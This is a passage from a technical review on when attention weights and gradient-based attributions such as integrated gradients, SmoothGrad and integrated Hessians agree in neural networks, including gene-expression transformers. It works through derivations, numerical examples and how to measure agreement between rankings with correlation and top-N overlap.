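The choice of baseline can change how much credit each input gets. Sarpong and Commey use the example f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets 0.5. With a baseline of (1, 0), x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1, because only x₂ changes along the line. Both results are valid, since they explain changes from different starting points. (Gradient × input gives each input 1, for a total of 2, although f is only 1.) A biologist would have to decide whether to compare a cell with an average cell or with one in which no gene is active. If the baseline has no active genes, the line passes through cells in which every gene has, say, 30 percent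 of its activity, and a network trained on real cells may behave erratically on them.

DeepLIFT, the method introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, also uses a baseline but doesn't follow a path from it to the input. It compares each unit's activation with its activation at the baseline and passes the differences backward, so regions where the gradient is zero don't block them. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. Gradients and integrated gradients don't have this problem.

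Sequences of letters don't allow small changes, because one can't raise an A in an RNA molecule by 0.01. The direct approach is to try the three other letters at every position, which takes 3,000 runs of the model for a sequence of 1,000 letters. Protein researchers do the same with amino acids and call the resulting table the categorical Jacobian. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* tested gradients as a substitute that takes less computation. Its version integrates the gradient along part of the line from the real sequence to one made of a single repeated letter. How closely the results matched those from real substitutions depended on the complexity of the model, so a good match in one network may not carry over to another.

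### Noise, averaging and sorting

Gradients are also noisy. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and its gradient jumps when the input crosses from one piece to another, so two nearly identical inputs can have quite different gradients. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradients over many copies of the input, each with different random numbers added. Sarpong and Commey show that the average of signed gradients is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the network. This is no longer true if the researcher takes absolute values before averaging. The amount of added noise is another setting that can affect the ranking.

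Averaging over examples also requires choosing whether to keep the derivatives' signs. If gene A raises the prediction for B by 2 per unit in half of the cells and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the signed average is 0 and the average of the absolute values is 2. The signed average suits a search for relationships that always have the same direction, but in any other search it can hide a strong relationship. Taking a single derivative at the average cell, as Ota does, can also miss a strong relationship. For f = x² with inputs of 1 and −1, the derivative at the average input is 0, though its absolute value is 2 at both actual inputs.

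Sorting all pairs together assumes that the rows of the Jacobian are comparable, but unlike the rows of an attention table, they don't each add up to 1. If the network's prediction for one gene varies ten times as much as its predictions for the others, that gene's whole row may be ten times larger and fill the top of the list. To avoid this, a researcher can multiply each entry by the standard deviation of the input and divide it by that of the output, or rank the inputs separately for each output. They should also leave out the diagonal, since a gene's sensitivity to itself isn't a relationship between two genes.

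### How much gradient methods disagree

Rahman, Shuva and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation*, computed three gradient scores for the same networks, which predict cognitive test scores from brain scans of children aged about ten. In the models they selected for explanation, integrated gradients and gradient × input had a correlation of at least 0.96. The plain derivative, often called saliency, had near-zero or negative correlations with both. For crystallized cognition, which reflects accumulated knowledge, the derivative's correlation with integrated gradients was −0.35.

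The close agreement isn't surprising, because both scores multiply a derivative by the input's value, and with a baseline of zero they are identical if the slope is constant along the line. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that either score is right, as Rahman and colleagues note.

The gap between gradient × input and saliency may come partly from the averaging. The study averaged signed scores over participants before taking absolute values, and it had standardized the inputs, so most have an average near zero. In a linear network, the average of gradient × input is the input's weight times the input's average, which for most inputs is close to zero even if the weight is large. The average derivative is the weight itself, so the two scores would rank the inputs differently even in a linear network.

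In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) compared more methods on more networks. They trained convolutional networks to recognize nine diagnoses in electrocardiograms, ten times per diagnosis with different random starting values. They then applied 12 attribution methods, most of them based on gradients. Saliency agreed best with SmoothGrad. Gradient × input did not correlate with either, but correlated moderately with the methods that use a baseline. Correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.96 within the baseline group and were uniformly low between families. So the split between methods in the brain study also appears in a different kind of data, with correlations computed separately for each electrocardiogram before any averaging.

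Integrated gradients and gradient × input are not nearly identical in every case, however. Liu and colleagues deleted the words that each method ranked highest and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct next word. On one set of passages, the combined drop for Qwen2.5 3B was 1.39 with both methods. For Llama 3.2 3B, it was 1.12 with gradient × input and 0.69 with integrated gradients, so the two methods must have picked different words.

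Even a single method gives different results after retraining. When Arends and colleagues compared networks that differed only in their random starting values, the average correlation between the maps was between 0.41 and 0.65 for most methods, and 0.82 for SmoothGrad. Some of the order in any one gradient ranking is therefore due to chance in training. The result of a comparison with attention weights can depend on which gradient score and which trained copy of the network the researcher uses.

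### Scores for interactions

All of these scores measure influence. Scores for interactions, such as the one in *SmoothHess* (2023), use the second derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ instead. The Hessian of an output is the table of all its second derivatives. The Jacobian has one entry per input and output, whereas the Hessian has one per pair of inputs for each output. With 2,361 genes, there are about 2.8 million pairs per output, or 6.6 billion across all outputs.

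*H-Sets* (2026), a method for images, reduces the work by starting from the pixel with the highest integrated gradient in a segment of the picture. It looks for that pixel's strongest partners, then for their partners. This can miss a pair in which neither pixel has a high score by itself.

A more basic problem is that ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. For example, consider f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where each input is 0 or 1. The inputs interact, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. But the second derivative is zero everywhere except on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, where it doesn't exist. Transformers have this problem to a lesser degree, because their softmax is a smooth function.

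*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) replaces each ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus, a smooth curve (1/β) log(1 + exp(βx)) that approaches the ReLU as β grows. The network doesn't need retraining, but the score then depends on β. In the example at (1, 1), the second derivative is 0.20 for β = 1 and 0.00045 for β = 10.

Their method, integrated Hessians, avoids relying on a single point. It applies integrated gradients twice, asking how much input j contributes to the score of input i:

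Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ st · ∂²f(x′ + st(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ds dt, for i ≠ j.

The path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) crosses the crease, so the interaction score in the example approaches 0.17 rather than 0 as β grows. Integrating along a path also helps with saturation. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on the XOR function, which is high when exactly one of two inputs is on. The network is flat at all four combinations of inputs, so its Hessian is zero at each of them, but the integrated version gives a negative interaction when both inputs are on. In a sentiment model, it gave "painfully", a negative word in most contexts, a large positive interaction with "funny".

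Integrated Hessians doesn't completely separate interactions from individual effects. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ are each 0.25. The method assigns the remaining 0.5 of the output to the two inputs individually, although neither has any effect when the other is zero. The scores are still useful for ranking pairs, and they take less computation than some alternatives. For 1,000 examples with 500 inputs each, Janizek and colleagues estimated that a sampling version of the Shapley interaction index, which switches groups of inputs on and off, would take 1,000 hours.

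## Why the two rankings can agree and where they separate

In a network with a single attention layer, the attention weight is a factor in the input gradient, so the two rankings tend to be similar. The gradient's other factors can change the order. Lopardo and colleagues derived the exact relationship for a small text classifier. Their formula gives the conditions under which the rankings must match, and it is a good starting point for working out how more heads, more layers and the other parts of a real transformer affect the match.

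### The gradient of one attention layer

The classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative. It uses only the output vector of the [CLS] token, so only one row of attention weights matters. Suppose for now that the layer has one head. Let αⱼ be the attention weight from [CLS] to word j, vⱼ = xⱼW₃ the word's value vector, and r the readout, a fixed vector that turns the head's output into the classifier's score f. Then

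f = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ, where uⱼ = r · vⱼ.

The number uⱼ is the score the text would get if all the attention went to word j. The actual score is the weighted average of these numbers.

A change in the embedding of word j affects f in two ways. It changes uⱼ, one of the numbers in the average (the value path), and it changes the word's key, which changes the attention weights (the weight path).

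If the attention weights stay fixed, only the value path contributes to the derivative of f. The derivative is then αⱼa, where a = W₃r is the same vector for every word.

To get the weight path, we keep the numbers uⱼ fixed and raise the attention score sⱼ by a small amount h. The softmax raises αⱼ by about αⱼ(1 − αⱼ)h and lowers every other weight αₜ by about αⱼαₜh. Together these changes alter f by about αⱼ(uⱼ − f)h, so more attention to word j raises the output if uⱼ is above the weighted average f and lowers it if uⱼ is below. The score sⱼ depends on xⱼ through the key, and its derivative with respect to xⱼ is b = W₂q/√d, where q is the query of [CLS] and d is the number of entries in a key. The vector b is also the same for every word.

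The full gradient is the sum of the two parts:

∂f/∂xⱼ = αⱼa + αⱼ(uⱼ − f)b.

The numbers αⱼ(uⱼ − f) add up to zero over all the words, because weighted deviations from a weighted average always cancel. This reflects how giving one input more attention weight leaves less for the others. *DeltaTrace* (2026), an attribution method for language models, also takes this into account.

The formula treats the query as a constant. This is correct for the words in this classifier, because [CLS] is the same token in every text. But in a layer that connects genes to genes, the query for gene B depends on B's own activity. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) derives the extra term this adds. In a single layer, the term affects only the sensitivity of B to itself, which a ranking of pairs leaves out.

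### When the rankings match exactly

With one head and fixed weights, the gradient for word j is αⱼa. Its L1 or L2 norm is αⱼ times that of a, so ranking the words by either norm gives the attention ranking.

A match across all pairs also requires a shared readout. In a gene model, each predicted gene may have its own readout and therefore its own vector a. The rankings still match within one predicted gene's row, but they may differ when pairs from several genes are sorted together, because these vectors can have different lengths.

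Gradient × input doesn't match the attention ranking even in this simple case. Multiplying the gradient αⱼa by the input xⱼ gives αⱼuⱼ, so a word with a large attention weight scores near zero if its value hardly affects the readout. Cui and colleagues get the same score by multiplying an attention weight by the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (Cui and Fan, 2026) proves that this derivative is the gradient at the head's output multiplied by the input's value vector, which here is uⱼ. So a score built from attention can equal one built from input gradients, even when the raw attention weights give a different ranking.

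When the weights are free to change, the rankings can still match if the weight path is weak. Suppose (uⱼ − f)b is at most ε times as long as a for every word j, where ε < 1. The norm of each gradient then lies between (1 − ε) and (1 + ε) times αⱼ‖a‖. Two words are certain to have the same order in both rankings if the larger attention weight is more than (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times the smaller. For ε = 0.2, this factor is 1.5.

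The two rankings are therefore more likely to disagree when attention is nearly uniform, because most of the ratios are then close to 1 and even a very weak weight path can change the order. Agreement is more likely when attention is concentrated on a few inputs, at least at the top of the list.

Lopardo and colleagues think the factor αⱼ partly explains the correlations others have measured between attention and gradients. They also expect attention averaged over heads to correlate with the signed mean and the L1 norm of the gradient, but not with the L2 norm. With one head and fixed weights, both norms are exactly proportional to attention, so a difference between them would have to come from the weight path or from combining several heads.

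### An example with three inputs

A network with single numbers in place of vectors shows how the order can change. The three inputs are 0.1, 2.0 and −1.0, each input also serves as its own value, and the constants a and b are both 1. The attention score of an input is the input plus a fixed term for its position. With position terms of 2.59, 0 and 1.90, the scores are 2.69, 2.00 and 0.90, and the softmax turns them into attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

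The output is the weighted average, 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 2.0 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.56. The gradient for each input is its attention weight times (1 + input − 0.56).

| Input | Value | Attention weight | Value path | Weight path | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.600 | −0.276 | 0.324 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.432 | 0.732 | 1.464 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0.100 | −0.156 | −0.056 | 0.056 |

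Attention ranks the inputs 1, 2, 3. The size of the gradient ranks them 2, 1, 3, and the size of gradient × input ranks them 2, 3, 1.

Input 2 overtakes input 1 because of the weight path. Raising input 2 raises its score, which moves attention toward the largest value. Raising input 1 moves attention toward a value below the average, which cancels almost half of the direct effect. If b were 0.1 instead of 1, and the position terms changed to keep the same attention weights, the gradients would be 0.572, 0.343 and 0.084, which matches the attention order.

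The three gradient × input scores add up to 1.55, but the output is only 0.56. With the attention weights treated as constants, the scores are 0.06, 0.60 and −0.10, which add up to 0.56. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) trace such mismatches to the covariance between the attention scores and the inputs. They measured the mismatch in trained transformers. In a model that recognizes handwritten digits, the total of gradient × input tended to fall as the output rose. They therefore propose treating the attention weights as constants when computing gradient × input.

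Setting input 2 to zero lowers the output by 0.61, while gradient × input predicts a drop of 1.46. *DeltaTrace* splits such a finite change exactly into a value path, which is the change in values times the average of the old and new weights, and a weight path, which is the change in weights times the average of the old and new values. Here the value path accounts for 0.35 of the drop and the weight path for 0.26. Setting input 1 to zero lowers the output by 0.03, and setting input 3 to zero raises it by only 0.003. The change for input 3 is so small because its attention weight more than doubles to 0.23, and the loss of attention to the other inputs almost cancels the gain from removing a negative value.

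Attention sinks are a special case in which attention and gradients can agree but both be misleading. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined a head in the first layer of the language model Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise gives most of its weight to the marker at the start of the text. The start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest. If uⱼ is zero for the marker, the formula gives a gradient of αⱼ(a − fb), which can still be large because αⱼ is large. Attention and the gradient norm could then both rank the marker first even though it adds nothing to the output. Gradient × input, computed with the attention weights held fixed, would be zero for the marker.

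### Several heads

When a layer has several heads, the gradient adds their signed contributions, while the usual attention score averages their weights without signs. Suppose the output is the average of two heads with fixed weights. One head has weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, with a equal to 1, and the other has weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, with a equal to −1.

The average attention weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so input 1 ranks first, as it does by the maximum over heads. Its gradient is zero because the two heads use it with equal strength in opposite directions. The gradients of the other two inputs are 0.15 and −0.15. The two rankings differ here because the readouts differ. No way of averaging the attention weights alone could reproduce the gradient ranking, because the weights don't contain the readouts.

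Cui and Fan show that a model's output can depend heavily on keeping its attention heads separate. They changed the last attention layer of the image part of CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, from several heads to one without changing the learned parameters. The scores for two correct pairs of image and caption fell from 29.1 and 35.1 to about 17.5. The score for one wrong pair rose from 16.3 to 22.5, above the new scores of both correct pairs. Averaging attention tables for a ranking doesn't change the model, but the averaged table doesn't correspond to any head in it.

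### Inputs that mix before the attention layer

The formula gives the gradient with respect to the vectors that enter the attention layer. If these vectors are already mixtures of words, computing the gradient with respect to the words also requires backpropagating through the mixing.

Suppose an attention layer gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to positions 1 and 2. The vector at position 1 is 0.3 times word 1 plus 0.7 times word 2, and the vector at position 2 is 0.1 times word 1 plus 0.9 times word 2. If the output is the weighted sum of these vectors and the weights are held fixed, the gradient is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26 for word 1 and 0.74 for word 2. Attention ranks position 1 first, but the output depends more on word 2. Both rankings are correct for what they describe, and a researcher makes a mistake only by treating the weight on position 1 as the weight on word 1.

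In the one-layer formula, if all the uⱼ are equal, the weight path is zero and the gradient norm follows attention exactly. After mixing in earlier layers, similar vectors entering a layer don't guarantee that the two rankings agree. The vectors may be similar because each one already contains information from the whole text, and then the gradients for the words needn't follow attention at all.

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, studied classifiers that put an attention layer on top of an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and carries information forward. The LSTM's vectors at different positions were similar, with an average cosine similarity to their mean of 0.43 to 0.77, depending on the dataset. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.) When they added a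 penalty for similarity during training, the cosine fell by at least 70 percent on every dataset. The correlation between attention and gradients rose on 13 of the 14 datasets, including from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon reviews. On the other, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 0.58 to 0.51. These results fit with the higher agreement that others have measured for simple encoders, which mix the words less or not at all.

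### Skip connections and feed-forward layers

With a skip connection, the output for gene B depends on B's own vector even if B's attention weight on itself is zero. This moves B's own input up in the gradient ranking but leaves the attention ranking unchanged. In a single layer, this affects only the diagonal of the table. With more layers, B's vector may already contain information from gene A, which the skip connection carries forward without further attention to A.

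A feed-forward layer transforms the vector at each position separately. If it comes after the attention layer, it replaces the fixed readout r with a local one that depends on the current example. All inputs to one output share this readout, so with one head and fixed weights the two rankings still match within an example. Across examples, the readout can change in size or become zero, which affects an average of gradients over many cells but not an average of attention weights.

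A feed-forward layer before the attention layer reduces the agreement between the rankings more, because it multiplies each input's gradient by a different factor. If the layer's output is flat around the value of input j, the gradient for that input is zero whatever its attention weight. Gene models have a similar step at the beginning, where they compute part of a gene's embedding from its measured activity. The derivative with respect to the activity includes the slope of that computation, which can differ between a silent gene and an active one, so two genes with equal attention weights can have quite different gradients.

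Transformers also contain layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their spread. Doubling the vector leaves the result almost unchanged, so the derivative in the vector's direction is close to zero. Gradient × input, summed over the vector's entries, measures this derivative. Ali and colleagues prove that normalization shrinks this sum almost to zero unless the constant added in the denominator is large compared with the variance.

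One experiment compared the effects of treating the attention weights and the normalization factors as constants when computing gradient × input. It started with an empty text, added the words in the order each method ranked them, and measured the average probability of the correct class, so a higher score means a better ranking. On film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, gradient × input scored 0.847. It scored 0.855 with fixed attention weights and 0.907 with fixed normalization factors. The last layer's average attention weights scored 0.712. Over nine datasets, fixing the attention weights changed the score by at most 0.025. The gradient's path through the attention weights therefore seems to have mattered less in these models than the normalization, though the experiment measured the quality of the rankings and not their agreement with attention.

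### Many layers

In a model with several layers, the chain rule multiplies the layers' derivatives. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) splits the derivative of every layer of an image transformer into one part that treats the layer's multipliers as fixed and another that comes from changes in them. For an attention layer, these are the value path and the weight path. A stack of 12 attention layers then has 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of paths. Only one uses the value path in every layer, and it is the one most closely related to attention rollout.

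Changes in the multipliers can dominate the derivative even when the multipliers are almost constant. If a layer multiplies its input x by 1 + 0.01 sin(1000x), the multiplier never differs from 1 by more than 1 percent. Near x = 1, its changes can add as much as 10 to the derivative, compared with about 1 from the multiplier itself. Wróbel and colleagues drop this part of the derivative because tiny changes in the input alter it greatly, so their explanation is no longer an ordinary gradient.

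In deeper layers the query also depends on the words. In the three-input example, suppose the score is the query times the input plus the position term, with a query of 1. The derivative of the output with respect to the query is then 0.99, which is larger than its derivative with respect to any of the three inputs. The gradient for a word that helped form the query in an earlier layer would include part of this sensitivity, even if the word's position had almost no attention weight in the current layer.

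Barbero and colleagues derive an upper bound on the gradient in a network with L layers and H heads per layer:

‖∂xᵢ⁽ᴸ⁾/∂xⱼ⁽⁰⁾‖ ≤ Cᴸ × (sum over all paths from j to i of the products of weights along each path).

The left side is the sensitivity of the final vector at position i to input j. C is the largest factor by which any layer can stretch a change. The weight of each step in a path is the sum of the attention weights over all heads, plus 1/H if the step stays at the same position. The right side closely resembles rollout, so rollout should agree with gradients better than a single layer's weights do. But the bound only limits how large the gradient can be. Contributions along two paths can have opposite signs and cancel, whereas the products of attention weights always add up.

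The bound also leaves out the weight path, because Barbero and colleagues simplified the result by not differentiating the softmax. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024), which contains an earlier version of the bound, makes a similar assumption. A small value on the right-hand side of the bound therefore guarantees a small gradient only if the attention weights are fixed.

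*Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) shows that when a model averages the final vectors of all positions instead of using one of them, the bound for input j depends on the whole column of combined weights for j. Comparing such a model's gradient with a single row of attention weights would therefore overstate the disagreement between the two rankings.

In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) measured how agreement changes with depth. Using 1,800 texts of at most 64 tokens, they computed how strongly each BERT head's output depends on each vector entering the head. They scored each vector by the norm of its gradient, divided by the sum of the norms over all positions. The correlation between these scores and the attention weights was above 0.85 for 90 percent of the heads and above 0.7 for all but two. The gradients include the weight path, so that path didn't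 change the scores much in most heads.

Pascual and colleagues then computed the gradient of the same head outputs with respect to the original words. By the fourth layer or so, the correlation with attention had fallen below 0.5 for most heads, and in the last four layers the median was below 0.25. They attribute the decline to mixing between the words. But the gradients also pass through the feed-forward and normalization steps of all the earlier layers, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of those steps from the effects of mixing.

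The two rankings can separate for heads that attend mostly to the separator token [SEP]. Gradients traced back to the input words showed that these heads' outputs depended on much of the text, because the vector at [SEP] had collected information from it in earlier layers. Similarly, heads in the early layers attended mostly to earlier words and heads in the later layers mostly to later ones, but beyond the fourth layer their dependence on the original words was much more even. An attention ranking would have suggested a preference for later words that the input gradients didn't show.

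### What the one-layer result can predict

Lopardo and colleagues analyze a model with one layer, no skip connections and no feed-forward layers. They consider skip connections easy to add, but caution that their analysis may not apply directly to deeper networks, because approximation errors may accumulate and their assumptions may fail.

They also trained a larger classifier with six layers and six heads per layer, which reached 82 percent accuracy on film reviews. For one review, they compared the average attention in the first layer with LIME, a method that removes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the changes in the output. The correlation was −0.42, or 0.67 when they ignored the signs of the LIME scores. They say the correlation was negative because the model had classified the review as negative. The experiment suggests that first-layer attention can still carry information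 about the output of a deeper model. But it covers a single review and doesn't involve gradients, so it doesn't test whether the formula extends to six layers.

The conditions below therefore have different standing. Some follow from the formula for one layer, while others are expectations for deep models.

| Condition | Agreement between attention and gradients | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One head, fixed weights, shared readout, gradient norm as the score | Exact | Derived for one layer |
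| Weak weight path and attention weights that differ by large factors | High | Derived for one layer |
| Nearly uniform attention weights | Easily lost | Derived for one layer |
| Gradient × input as the score, with values of very different sizes | Often low | Derived for one layer |
| Heads with opposing readouts, averaged into one attention score | Often low | Derived for one layer |
| Late-layer attention compared with gradients to the original inputs | Low | Expected for deep models, measured in BERT |
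| Rollout instead of the weights of one late layer | Higher, but not exact | Expected for deep models |

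## Measuring agreement between two rankings

How well attention and gradients agree depends partly on the measure. The same two sets of scores can have a correlation of 0.98 by one common coefficient and 0.20 by another, and a measure that uses only the highest scores in each set may differ from both.

### Correlation over all pairs

Suppose a model gives these invented scores to the six pairs of four genes.

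| Pair | Attention weight | Gradient | Attention rank | Gradient rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.60 | 6.0 | 1 | 1 |
| A–C | 0.30 | 3.0 | 2 | 2 |
| A–D | 0.12 | 0.5 | 3 | 6 |
| B–C | 0.08 | 0.6 | 4 | 5 |
| B–D | 0.06 | 0.9 | 5 | 4 |
| C–D | 0.04 | 1.0 | 6 | 3 |

Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. With x̄ and ȳ as the average scores, it is

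r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²).

The averages are 0.20 and 2.0. The numerator of r is 2.302 and the two sums of squares are 0.236 and 23.42, so r = 0.98. The pair A–B contributes 1.6 of the 2.302.

Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's coefficient computed on the ranks. If there are no ties and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of item i, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

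The differences are 0, 0, 3, 1, 1 and 3, and their squares add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/210 = 0.43.

Kendall's coefficient compares the items two at a time. If C comparisons have the same order in both lists and D have opposite orders, it is

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Six items allow 15 comparisons. Nine have the same order and six have opposite orders, so τ = 0.20.

The three results differ because the last four gene pairs are in reverse order. Their scores are all small, so the reversal hardly affects Pearson's coefficient, but it affects the ranks as much as a reversal among large scores would. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses Spearman's coefficient for overall trends and Kendall's for single explanations, because Kendall's is more sensitive to local reversals.

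### Overlap at the top

A biologist who can test only 20 gene pairs cares mostly about the top 20. The top-N overlap counts the items among the N highest in both rankings. In the example, the top three share A–B and A–C, so the overlap is 2 of 3. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both lists. For k shared items it is k/(2N − k), here 2/4 = 0.5. Two lists of equal length must share two-thirds of their items to reach 0.5, so that value indicates more overlap than it seems to. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (2024) criticizes the index as fairly coarse for this kind of reason.

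Neither number depends on the order within the top N. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a stricter version that counts only items with the same rank in both lists, and another that also requires the same sign.

Rank-biased overlap avoids choosing a single N. It takes the share of common items at every depth d, written A_d, and gives less weight to greater depths:

RBO = ((1 − p)/p) × (A₁p + A₂p² + A₃p³ + …).

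The setting p lies between 0 and 1, and a small p concentrates the weight at the top (Corsi and Urbano, 2024, *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*). In the gene example, the shares at depths 1 to 6 are 1, 1, 0.67, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. If we assume a share of 1 beyond the end of the list, the result with p = 0.5 is 0.92. With p = 0.9, the first ten depths carry 65 percent of the weight.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

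Two unrelated rankings can share some top items by chance. If there are M items, each of the N items in the first top-N list has a probability of N/M of also being in the second, so the expected overlap is N × N/M = N²/M. For two top-20 lists from 1,000 items, chance overlap is 400/1,000 = 0.4. An overlap of 2 is five times chance, even though it is only 10 percent of the list. With the 896 DNA positions in Ota's earlier model, chance overlap is 0.45, so an overlap of 2.2 out of 20 is also about five times chance.

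The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of exactly k shared items when the rankings are unrelated:

P(k) = C(N, k) × C(M − N, N − k) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the two top-20 lists, the probability is 0.665 for no shared items and 0.277 for one. That leaves 0.058 for two or more, so an overlap of five times chance in a single comparison isn't quite significant at the usual 5 percent level. Three or more shared items would have a probability of only 0.006. An average of 2 over 100 independent pairs of lists would be overwhelming evidence against chance, because the standard error of that average is about 0.06.

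The test assumes that any set of N items is equally likely to be at the top. Gene pairs can violate this assumption because one gene with large scores can bring many of its pairs into a top list together. A researcher can allow for this by shuffling the gene names in one of the two tables many times and recomputing the overlap each time.

Two lists can overlap far more than expected by chance and still differ in many of their entries. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) ranks the internal connections of language models before and after they are trained to follow instructions. For the model Qwen, the two top-50 lists shared 28 connections, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.39. The probability of so much overlap by chance was 3 × 10⁻⁹³, but 22 of the connections in each list were missing from the other.

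### When correlation and overlap disagree

Spearman's coefficient can be close to 1 even when two rankings have none of their top 20 pairs in common. Suppose two rankings of 1,000 pairs are identical except that the first 20 pairs have changed places with the next 20. Each of these 40 pairs has moved by 20 ranks, so the squared differences add up to 16,000 and the coefficient is 0.9999. A biologist who tested the top 20 pairs would run entirely different experiments depending on the method.

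The opposite can also happen. If the top 20 are the same in both rankings and the other 980 are in unrelated orders, Spearman's coefficient averages only 0.06. Pearson's coefficient could still be high. For example, it is about 0.89 if the top 20 all score 1 and the others score 0, with independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 added to each score.

### What distorts the numbers

Most attention weights and gradients are small, and the order among nearly equal scores may be mostly noise. *DifFRACT* (2026), a method for tracing connections inside image-generating models, compares predicted influences with measured ones. In the part of the model that handles text, the median Pearson correlation was 0.76, but the median Spearman correlation was 0.56. Scatter among pairs with small and medium influence, which had similar predicted values, lowered the Spearman correlation.

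Exact ties can inflate agreement. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, looked for the ten most important attention heads in each of two models that predict steps of mathematical proofs. One was an ordinary transformer, and the other was trained with 75 percent of its parameters kept at zero. The average Jaccard index between the two sets of heads was 0.666, but many heads had the same score, and the computer had picked among them in numerical order. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the index fell to 0.028. A separate analysis with no ties at the cutoff gave 0.00585, compared with 0.00534 for random choices.

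Measured agreement between two gene rankings could be inflated if many derivatives are exactly zero and the software lists tied genes alphabetically. Corsi and Urbano found this inflation in search engine rankings when tied documents were ordered by name. If one ranking serves as a reference, they recommend averaging the measure over all possible ways of breaking the ties. Without a reference, they correct the measure for the information lost to the ties.

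The measured agreement also depends on N. For Qwen's connections, the Jaccard index in *Rewired or Gated?* was 0.67 for the top 10 and 0.35 for the top 1,000. Over the same range, it fell from 0.67 to 0.47 in a second model and from 0.67 to 0.40 in a third. Someone who chose N after seeing the results could call the agreement high or low in all three models, so the study fixed N at 50 in advance.

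For a fixed N, two top-N lists share more items by chance when there are fewer items to choose from. The sentence pairs in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) have 5 to 113 tokens, with an average of 21. By the chance formula, two unrelated top-4 lists share 3.2 tokens when there are 5 to choose from, 0.76 when there are 21 and 0.14 when there are 113. Rank-biased overlap also depends on the number of items. At p = 0.9, two unrelated rankings average about 0.44 for 20 items and 0.01 for 1,000.

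Kamp and colleagues propose choosing N separately for each sentence and method, by counting the tokens that score higher than both neighbors and above the sentence's average. N averaged 4.5 for one method that removes words and 7.3 for integrated gradients. Gradient × input agreed with the other methods more than it did under a fixed N of 1 to 5, but not more than under larger fixed values. Some of the gain may come from longer lists. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), which refines the method, warns that too large an N adds unimportant tokens and artificially raises agreement.

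One can also take the smallest set of items that accounts for a given share of the total score in each ranking and measure how much the two sets overlap. Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) did this in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* to compare the words that matter for predicting brain activity with those that matter for predicting the next word. The Jaccard index was 0.1 to 0.2 for sets with up to 10 percent of the total score and above 0.8 for sets with 98 percent. Since the larger sets contain most of the text, even random sets of the same size would overlap heavily. Proietti and colleagues therefore drew random sets of matching sizes at every threshold and found that the real overlap was low but clearly above chance.

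Dropping the signs of the scores can reverse a result. If one method's scores are the negatives of another's, their correlation is −1 with the signs and 1 without them. Attention weights have no sign, so it usually makes more sense to compare them with absolute gradients. If both methods give signed scores, as two gradient methods do, dropping the signs hides cases in which one method scores a gene as an activator and the other scores it as a repressor.

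Finally, a researcher can compute a correlation for each example and average the results, or pool the scores from all examples and compute one correlation. Suppose that ranking words by attention and by gradient gives exactly opposite orders within each of two texts, one with three words and one with six. The average Spearman correlation is −1. But if every word in the shorter text has a larger attention weight and a larger gradient than every word in the longer one, the pooled correlation is 0.35, which is positive only because of the difference between the texts.

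With a gene model, one can also average each pair's scores over the cells and then correlate the two methods' averages. Averaging cancels much of the noise, so this correlation is often higher than the one in a typical cell. It measures whether the methods agree about the average cell rather than within individual cells.

### Linear or rank correlation

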